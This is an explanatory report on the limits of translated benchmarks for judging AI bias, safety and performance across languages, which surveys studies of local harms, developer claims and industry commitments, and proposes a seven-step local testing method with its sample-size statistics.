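Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, examined how far translated bias scores can be trusted. The study used 362 English items, mostly from BBQ and StereoSet, another American test. Google Translate put them into seven languages, and ten open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters rated the results. Each item has one continuation that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it:

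stereotype score = p(fits) ÷ (p(fits) + p(goes against))

Here p is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to each token of the continuation. A score of 0.5 means no preference, and a higher score means the model leans towards the stereotype.

| Language | Average stereotype score | Stereotyped continuation preferred | Correlation with English, item by item |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.536 | 63% | – |
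| Spanish | 0.528 | 57% | 0.31 |
| Chinese | 0.517 | 54% | 0.28 |
| Korean | 0.510 | 54% | 0.13 |
| Hindi | 0.506 | 54% | 0.20 |
| Swahili | 0.505 | 51% | 0.20 |

The average score was below the English level for every model in every language, a total of 70 combinations. Some of these drops could have come from changes in wording, so Kumar also had the English items translated into German, Finnish or Japanese and back. The drops in Hindi, Korean and Swahili were clearly larger than this rewording could explain. Those in French, Chinese and Arabic were borderline, and the Spanish drop was no larger than the effect of rewording.

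The results for individual items do not support the claim that these models are less biased in Hindi than in English, though a developer could easily make it. An item's English score predicted its translated score poorly, with a correlation of 0.23 across all languages, compared with 0.48 when the item was reworded in English. One item concerns an elderly woman setting up a smartphone. In English (0.83) and Chinese (0.88), the model Aya-23 strongly preferred the continuation in which she needed constant help, but in Spanish (0.32) it preferred the one in which she managed alone.

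Such reversals can lower an average without making a model neutral. Scores of 0.70 and 0.60 average 0.65, and scores of 0.65 and 0.35 average 0.50, but in both pairs the scores are on average 0.15 away from the neutral score of 0.5. The English items came from tests of American stereotypes, so if a model's preferences follow a different pattern in Hindi, its Hindi average on these items will tend towards 0.5.

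Kumar tested several other explanations:

- **Poor understanding.** If the models had simply been indifferent in other languages, individual scores would have moved towards 0.5. They generally stayed as far from it as in English. The drop also remained when the study kept only items on which models could easily tell a sensible continuation from an unrelated one.
- **Unreliable scores.** When another model reworded some of the Hindi items in Hindi, the old and new scores had a correlation of 0.84.
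- **Bad translation.** A language model judged that 69% of the translations fully kept the contrast between the two continuations. These alone dropped nearly as far below reworded English as the full set (0.018 against 0.020).

The remaining possibilities are that the models have different associations in each language or that even a faithful translation changes what an item expresses. The study cannot distinguish between them, and no native speakers reviewed the translations. It also covers only small models and measures which sentence a model assigns a higher probability, which may differ from what the model would write to a user.

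BharatBBQ, by contrast, found that five families of open models showed more bias in Indian languages than in English on its questions. The two studies used different models and scores, but we would expect this difference if models learn Indian stereotypes mainly from text in Indian languages and American ones mainly from English text.

### Undocumented cultural choices

Most makers of non-English bias tests do not explain how they dealt with cultural differences. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025), in *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, reviewed 106 papers that used 124 bias tests. For only 36.3% of the tests did the papers record which cultural problems came up and how they were solved. For another 52.4%, local annotators or experts had taken part, but the papers did not record these details. The remaining 11.3% showed no attention to culture. Some of the tests without this record may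 have been adapted carefully, but readers cannot confirm that from the papers.

The documented cases show that a plain translation would miss local categories and stereotypes. Researchers in Sweden and South Korea merged race with ethnicity and nationality because the American categories did not fit. A Chinese test added household registration, the official status that ties people to a city or a rural area, and a Korean one added family structure and marital status. Prejudices found everywhere can also take local forms. Women in workshops in rural India, for example, associated men with curiosity and women with reserve. Gender was a subject of 87% of the papers, so other kinds of prejudice have had much less attention.

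### Whose hate speech?

Researchers test hate speech detection software on collections of posts that people have labelled. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 75 such collections in eight languages. English accounted for 39% of those available by 2023, down from 100% in 2016. The English posts whose country could be identified came mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom, while India, Nigeria and Pakistan were underrepresented relative to their numbers of English speakers. These results are uncertain because locations were known for only 8% of the English posts.

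Software developed on such data may miss attacks on groups that rarely appear in the data, such as the Fulani, an ethnic group often targeted in Nigeria. It may also flag harmless language, such as a common short form of "Pakistani" that is a racial slur in the United Kingdom but a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan. Both mistakes can happen entirely in English, so a separate test for each language would not be enough.

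Labels can have the same problem. None of the English collections reported both where the posts came from and where the people labelling them lived. In one case, 48% of the workers who labelled English tweets were from Venezuela.

A follow-up study, *HateDay* (2024), measured the consequences using 240,000 tweets sampled at random from a single day, covering eight languages and four countries where people tweet mainly in English. Detection software performed much worse on these tweets than on the usual academic test sets, especially in non-European languages.

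### Global and local harms

Safety tests send chatbots harmful requests and check the responses. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, paid native speakers of eight languages to write 7,419 such requests, known as the Aya red-teaming data. The writers labelled a harm global if people everywhere would recognise it, and local if understanding it required knowledge of a culture or its history. One Filipino request asks why the Badjao should not be educated. Outsiders may not know that the Badjao are an indigenous group long excluded from schooling in the Philippines.

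About a third of the requests (34%) were local, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. The share in English was 42%, so an English test also contains harms local to English speakers. The writers worked from a list of harm categories, so the figures do not measure how often people encounter each kind of harm.

Some later benchmarks include more local material, but many still do not. In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of safety and 10 of general abilities. They scored each on nine features from 0 to 2. For local harms, 0 meant that the makers applied Western categories everywhere, 1 that they added some local ones, and 2 that they derived the categories locally. The safety benchmarks averaged 0.81 on this feature. In the published scores, twelve got 0, eight got 1 and seven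 got 2. The two raters agreed only moderately overall, but they agreed most on this feature.

IndoSafety is one of the exceptions. It has seven categories specific to Indonesia, including regional separatism, supernatural beliefs and distortions of Pancasila, the state philosophy. CultureGuard adapted only surface details, replacing American social security numbers with India's Aadhaar numbers but keeping the Western list of harms.

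Local harms can also be subtle. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice a cultural problem in a minor detail of an ordinary request. In one Turkish case, the user mentions planning to throw away bread, which many people in Türkiye consider disrespectful. On average, ten leading models noticed such problems in 69.5% of American cases, but in only 38.5% of Turkish and 37.7% of Indian ones. The cases differ between countries, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. Language seems to matter too, because for non-European countries, models noticed more of the problems when the requests were in English.

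The models often failed to apply customs they could identify when asked directly. Across all ten countries, they recognised a problem 83.2% of the time when a short question focused on it, compared with 49.9% when it was a detail in a longer request. A quiz about local customs would therefore overstate how well a model avoids giving offence.

### Translating local questions

A translated test can cover local harms if the original does. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) used 500 English prompts written by people with expertise in South Asian society, about topics such as caste, religious hatred, political manipulation and false cures for serious illnesses. Native speakers translated the prompts into 12 South Asian languages, and GPT-4o labelled ten models' answers as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal.

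A model's answers got the same label in every language for only 12.8% of prompts. Answers to a question about whether Brahmins are superior to other castes were unsafe in Hindi but safe or ambiguous in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi.

The 12.8% figure may overstate the inconsistency, because one different label out of 12 counts as disagreement. If the label in each language independently matched the usual one 84% of the time, all 12 would match for only about 12% of prompts. Some differences also come from GPT-4o's mistakes, as its agreement with human reviewers was good but far from perfect (a kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

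### Are some harms universal?

A request for help with poisoning someone is dangerous in any language. For such harms, testing a model with translations of the same requests is the best way to find out whether it is less safe in one language than another. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the same 75 harmful requests in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but five to eight in each of Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The smallest of these differences could be due to chance.

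Training results also suggest that models learn something general about harm. Aakanksha and colleagues trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on global harms, local harms or both. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after training.

| Safety training | Global harms | Local harms |
|---|---|---|
| None (calculated from the reported reductions) | 36 | 26 |
| Global harms only | 12.2 | 10.7 |
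| Local harms only | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Both | 12.9 | 10.6 |

Training on global harms alone reduced harmful answers to local requests by more than half. Training on local harms reduced harmful answers to both local and global requests even more, which is a reason to collect local examples even if the goal is to prevent global harms.

However, the harmful answers were identified using GPT-4. When people checked a sample from the model trained on both kinds, they judged 30.5% of the answers harmful, compared with 14.4% for GPT-4. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4 may be less reliable on local harms, so the true improvement on those harms could be smaller.

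Mustafa and Wu argue that harm does not depend on culture, but that people express it through words, references and political sensitivities that do. On this view, a translated request can test the general principle but miss its local form. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean benchmark of text and images, found that testing risks based on Korean social issues exposed failures that translated tests often miss.

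Even for universal harms, a low rate of unsafe answers is evidence of safety only if the model understood the request. Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models made for particular countries and found that several gave few unsafe answers because their replies were irrelevant or incoherent. They call this "comprehension-masked safety". Two of the models with the lowest rates of unsafe answers, the French-oriented CroissantLLM and the Turkish Kumru-2B, scored close to chance on Global MMLU.

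## What would support a claim that a system serves all language users equally?

To support a claim of equal service, a developer needs separate results for each language, based on questions that speakers of that language wrote about matters important to them. Each topic also needs enough questions to rule out a large gap in performance. The main multilingual results that developers publish are averages on translated tests, which support the narrower claim that a model answers the same exam questions well on average across many languages.

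### What developers claim now

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results on Global MMLU (the translated exam test) and MILU, which covers ten Indian languages and English. Anthropic describes MILU as a test of "culturally grounded knowledge". Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark*, which uses the smaller version of Global MMLU, provides independent scores for Google's models. Google's models, though not its newest, take the top three places.

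| Model | Test | Languages | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Global MMLU | 42 | 94.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Global MMLU | 42 | 89.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | MILU | 11 | 93.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | MILU | 11 | 89.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Global MMLU Lite | 16 | 93.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Global MMLU Lite | 16 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Global MMLU Lite | 16 | 92.2 |

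These scores are high, but each is an average, so performance could still be very poor in one language. Artificial Analysis also publishes a score for each language.

A flagship model's score also doesn't show how well other models serve their users. On Global MMLU, Sonnet 5 made almost twice as many mistakes as Fable 5.1.

The system card cautiously states that output quality "varies by language." An earlier version of Anthropic's customer documentation stated that Claude maintains "consistent relative performance across both widely spoken and lower-resource languages", but the table below that sentence did not support the claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 96.4% of its English score in Spanish but only 52.7% in Yoruba, and the two larger models listed reached about 80% in Yoruba.

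Even the 52.7% figure overstates Haiku 4.5's ability in Yoruba relative to English, because a model can get a quarter of MMLU's questions right by guessing. If Haiku 4.5 scored 90% in English, its Yoruba score would be about 47%. Assuming it guessed whenever it couldn't answer a question, it could answer about 87% of the questions in English and 30% in Yoruba without guessing.

OpenAI published *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for one of its flagship models, in Swahili and other languages. Its introduction gives scores of 98% on a test of research-level mathematics and 100% on a cybersecurity test, but it doesn't mention a language test, so Swahili speakers can't learn from it how well the model answers in Swahili. OpenAI's locally written test, IndQA, doesn't cover Swahili.

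For many languages, few tests are available. Uppadhyay and colleagues audited 51 benchmarks and found that at least 48 of the 219 languages appeared in only one dataset. The ten languages with the most digital resources had tests in a median of 14 kinds of task, such as mathematics, coding and safety. The 160 languages with the fewest resources typically had tests in one to three, often translation or sorting texts by sentiment. A developer could truthfully say that it had tested its model in one of these languages without testing it on health or law.

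### Two voluntary commitments

AI companies have promised twice in 2026 to improve this situation. In February, they signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the India AI Impact Summit. According to TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*, the signatories include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, and the Indian companies Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI.

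The companies promised to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in under-represented languages. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes both promises as voluntary. Greater Kashmir reports that the companies will work with governments and local organisations to develop datasets, benchmarks and expertise for the language tests.

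Together, the two promises could make usage-weighted scores possible. But the usage data are meant to inform policy on jobs, skills and productivity, so a company could keep its promise by publishing figures by country or occupation rather than by language. OpenAI, for example, reports ChatGPT use by country.

Some follow-up on testing came in July, when the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), guidance that cites the commitments. The Forum acknowledges that developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 languages. The guidance covers chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks, so it does not address whether a model gives a farmer or a patient good answers. The next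 summit would be an obvious occasion for the companies to present results. Partnership on AI's *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* says it will take place in Geneva in 2027.

The other promise, which 60 organisations made on 21 September, is broader. Their five-year goal is that an estimated 3.4 billion people who speak under-represented languages will be able to use AI "in their own language and voice". *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (Gates Foundation, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories. Others include Masakhane and AI4Bharat, which work on African and Indian languages, as well as Unicef, the World Bank and Senegal's digital ministry. The OpenAI Foundation signed, but OpenAI itself and Meta are not on the list.

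The signatories want to build open language data, track progress, turn the data into working tools and protect people's privacy and consent. They plan to develop the coalition's structure and governance over the coming year. The text of the commitment, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, contains no penalties or specific duties for any signatory.

The commitment sets a useful standard, that AI should "work well enough for speakers to accomplish what matters to them". This is close to requiring a minimum level of performance on the topics important to speakers, and a translated exam cannot show whether a model meets it. The commitment also calls for benchmarks that model makers use. If the coalition chose translated versions of MMLU, it could report steady progress without finding out whether people can do what matters to them.

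### A test in seven steps

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its chatbot serves people who use Swahili in Kenya as well as people who use English in the United Kingdom. It could test this claim as follows:

1. **Name the people and the product.** Swahili users in Kenya and Tanzania need different information about laws and public services. The product matters too, because a free voice app may work less well than a paid text version. If the app transcribes 90% of spoken questions correctly and the model then answers 85% of those correctly, only about 77% of spoken questions get a correct answer.
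2. **Estimate the topics from several sources.** Chat logs miss people who do not use the chatbot and questions that users have given up asking. The developer should also survey speakers and find out what people ask at clinics, public offices and farming helplines. If the sources disagree, it should keep each topic mix for the last step.
3. **Have speakers write questions on each topic.** The writers should know the subject locally, and a second person should answer each question independently. The developer should limit how many questions one person can write, and must not drop questions because a model got them right or wrong. The same rules apply to the English questions in the UK.
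4. **Add a shared set of questions in both languages.** These show how well the model handles the same task in each language. Half should be translated from Swahili and half from English, so that neither language always gets the translation.
5. **Use local graders.** Two people who know the topic should mark each answer separately, without knowing which system wrote it. They should also mark answers from local experts, which shows how hard the questions are. If the developer wants to use an AI grader, it should first compare the grader's marks with theirs in each language.
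6. **Publish a table of languages by topics.** Each score needs a margin of error and the number of questions behind it. The developer should also describe the writers and graders. Of the 51 benchmarks that Uppadhyay and colleagues audited, only eight gave information such as where annotators came from, and 17 disclosed what they were paid.
7. **Recalculate the overall scores with each topic mix.** This shows whether the conclusion depends on one estimate of what people ask.

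### Tests built with the people who will use them

Local knowledge affects which questions a test includes and how people phrase them. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in Western countries. A health test translated from English may contain few questions about its symptoms and treatment, even though Indian users may well ask about them.

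Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, built a set of tests called Samiksha with Indian community health workers. These workers know how people look for health information and what makes it hard to get. They told the developers which terms people use and how long people like answers to be. A test that only marks answers right or wrong would miss problems with length, because a correct answer can still be too long for someone reading it on a phone in a clinic.

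Uppadhyay and colleagues count Pariksha, another Indian effort, as community-driven. They cite it, along with later work on Samiksha, as evidence that AI graders often disagree with people when marking answers in several languages, especially languages with few digital resources. This disagreement is a good reason to pay local graders, even though they are slower and more expensive.

Both projects show that developers can involve local people in testing, but neither shows that any model serves two communities equally. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that benchmarks of this kind are scarce, and that those with the most local content usually cover few languages. A developer with users in 40 languages would have to repeat much of the work for each one.

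### Reading the results

Here are invented results for the Kenyan and British example, with 250 questions per topic in each language. The numbers after ± are margins of error in percentage points.

| Topic | English, UK (%) | Swahili, Kenya (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 92 ± 3 | 88 ± 4 |
| Schoolwork | 94 ± 3 | 92 ± 3 |
| Public services and law | 90 ± 4 | 70 ± 6 |
| Running a small business | 88 ± 4 | 76 ± 5 |
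| Shared questions | 93 ± 3 | 91 ± 4 |

On the shared questions, the model does about equally well in both languages. A developer with only a translated test would see just this row. The local questions show that the model is much less reliable on Kenyan public services, where it gives users a wrong answer 30% of the time.

The overall Swahili score depends on what people ask. The next table uses three possible topic mixes: one from chat logs, one from a survey of Swahili speakers and one for shopkeepers.

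| | Chat logs | Survey | Shopkeepers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 20% | 35% | 25% |
| Schoolwork | 60% | 20% | 5% |
| Public services and law | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| Running a small business | 10% | 15% | 45% |
| Usage-weighted score in Swahili | 87% | 82% | 78% |

Suppose the English score, weighted by what British users ask, is 91.5%. The gap between English and Swahili is then about 4 points with the chat logs, 10 with the survey and 13 for shopkeepers. The margin of error for each Swahili score is only two or three points, so the choice of topic mix affects the gap more than chance does. Testing more questions would not resolve the disagreement between the logs and the survey.

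The gap is smallest in the chat logs because many current users are students. That result may accurately describe today's service. But if shopkeepers stay away because the chatbot gives them bad advice, a score based on the logs overstates how well the service would work for everyone who might use it. Publishing all three scores lets readers see this difference.

### How many questions are enough?

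The usual margin of error for an accuracy score is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the accuracy, between 0 and 1, and n is the number of questions. If we repeated the test many times with new questions, a range of this size around the score would include the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The formula is only approximate for small tests and for scores near 0% or 100%.

| Questions | Margin at 50% accuracy | Margin at 90% accuracy |
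|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 points | 12 points |
| 100 | 10 points | 6 points |
| 250 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 2 points |

A test with 250 questions gives a fairly precise overall score. But if it covers ten topics equally, each topic has only 25 questions, and a score of 50% on one topic could mean a true accuracy anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

Small tests can make large gaps look unimportant. Suppose a model scores 90% on questions about public services in English and 70% in Swahili, with 25 questions in each language. The gap is 20 points and the margin of error is 21, so the developer could report "no statistically significant difference", although the model gave three times as many wrong answers in Swahili. With 250 questions in each language, the margin would be seven points and the same gap would be statistically significant.

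To show that a model performs about equally well in two languages, the developer has to rule out any gap large enough to matter. Suppose the model's true accuracy on a topic is 90% in both languages, and the developer wants to show that the gap is under five percentage points. With about 280 local questions per language, the margin of error on the measured gap is five points, so the developer succeeds only if the two scores are almost identical. An 80% chance of success requires about 760 questions per language. Testing four topics this way takes about 3,000 per language, and the chance of succeeding on all four is still only about 41%.

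Comparing two languages takes fewer questions when both are tested on the same ones, because questions that are hard in one language tend to be hard in the other. If the model is right in one language and wrong in the other on 10% of the questions, about 150 shared questions are enough to estimate the accuracy gap with a margin of error of five percentage points. Translated tests have this advantage, but only for topics that both communities have in common.

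Checking a minimum standard can take far fewer questions. A model that answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly has a true accuracy of roughly 83% to 94%, which is enough to show that it meets a standard of 80%. Stricter standards take more questions. To show with 95% confidence that a model is at least 99% accurate on drug doses, the developer would have to ask 299 questions and get no wrong answers.

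These calculations treat each question as independent, but questions by the same writer tend to resemble one another. Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective number of questions:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of questions per writer, and r measures how similar the results are for questions by the same writer. Suppose r is 0.05. If ten people write 25 questions each, the 250 questions give about as much information as 114 independent ones, and the margin of error at 50% accuracy grows from six points to nine. If 50 people write five questions each, the margin is about seven points. Hiring more writers is therefore often better than asking the same people for more questions.

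A large table will also contain some low scores by chance. If a model's true accuracy is 90% on each of ten topics, and each topic has 100 questions, its lowest score will typically be about 85%. A developer should retest a topic with new questions before announcing that it has found or fixed a weakness there.

### Cost, privacy and gaming

Local tests cost more than translated ones. Suppose each question takes one hour of paid work to write, check and mark, at $20 an hour. A test with 1,000 questions then costs $20,000 per language, or $580,000 for 29 languages. Xuan and colleagues spent close to $80,000 on their translated test, also in 29 languages, so the local tests would cost about seven times as much.

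Developers could lower the cost of testing by sharing tests, and the coalition behind the September commitment could organise this. Developers could also start with topics where mistakes do the most harm. A developer that cannot afford to test a language can leave that language out of its claim.

Privacy is a more serious problem for small communities. If 2,000 people use a chatbot in some language and 0.5% of them ask about a rare illness, neighbours might guess who those ten people are. The developer should merge rare topics before publishing a topic mix, or rely on surveys and on chats that people donate with informed consent. It doesn't need to publish real requests, because speakers can write new questions on the same topics. The published figures would be less detailed, and rare but important topics would need their own test questions.

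Developers can also raise their scores without improving the service. If a model was trained on an English test, its scores on translations of that test may rise too. Uppadhyay and colleagues warn that the usual checks can miss a leaked question in translation because they look for matching text. If a language has only one dataset, a leak can leave it with no usable score.

Keeping the test questions secret helps, and so does replacing them regularly, because a developer can record the questions that outside testers send to its model. The developer should also announce the topics, standards and topic mixes before it sees any results. Otherwise it could drop a topic such as public services from the table or choose the mix that gives the smallest gap between languages.

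Some preparation for a test is legitimate. If a developer collects Kenyan laws and official forms because it expects questions about them, its users benefit. Testing the model on new questions about the same topics would show whether it has learned the subject or only memorised the old answers.

Bhatia and colleagues want organisations independent of AI companies to run such tests. Some companies already give outside researchers access to their models, but the companies choose the researchers. Bhatia and colleagues argue that companies that do their own testing should regularly publish detailed data and tell the communities involved what has improved. Independent testers can have biases too, but they have less reason to hide a bad result in an average.

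### What each kind of evidence allows a developer to say

A developer can say something true and useful about its system's languages without running the full test, as long as its wording matches its evidence. The wording in this table applies only if the results are good enough to support it.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| An average on a translated test | "Averages 94% on a translated exam in 42 languages" |
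| A score for each language on the same questions | "Answers these exam questions about as accurately in Yoruba as in English" |
| Enough local questions on each important topic | "Meets our 80% standard on four everyday topics for Swahili users in Kenya" |
| Local questions and several topic mixes | "Answers 78% to 87% of these users' questions correctly, depending on what they ask" |
| Local tests of similar difficulty in both languages that rule out gaps of five points or more on every topic | "Serves Swahili users in Kenya and English users in the UK about equally well on these topics" |

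With the invented results above, the developer could use the fourth statement, as long as it says where the topic mixes came from. It could not use the third, because the model scores below 80% on public services and small businesses. Nor could it use the fifth, because of the 20-point gap on public services. It would be more helpful to tell Kenyan users that the chatbot is fairly reliable in Swahili for health and schoolwork, but that they should check its answers about public services with the office concerned.

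A claim about "all languages" goes beyond any of this evidence. Global MMLU covers 42 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, so even perfect scores in all 42 would not measure performance in the rest. The developer can name the languages it tested and say that it does not know how well the model works in the others.
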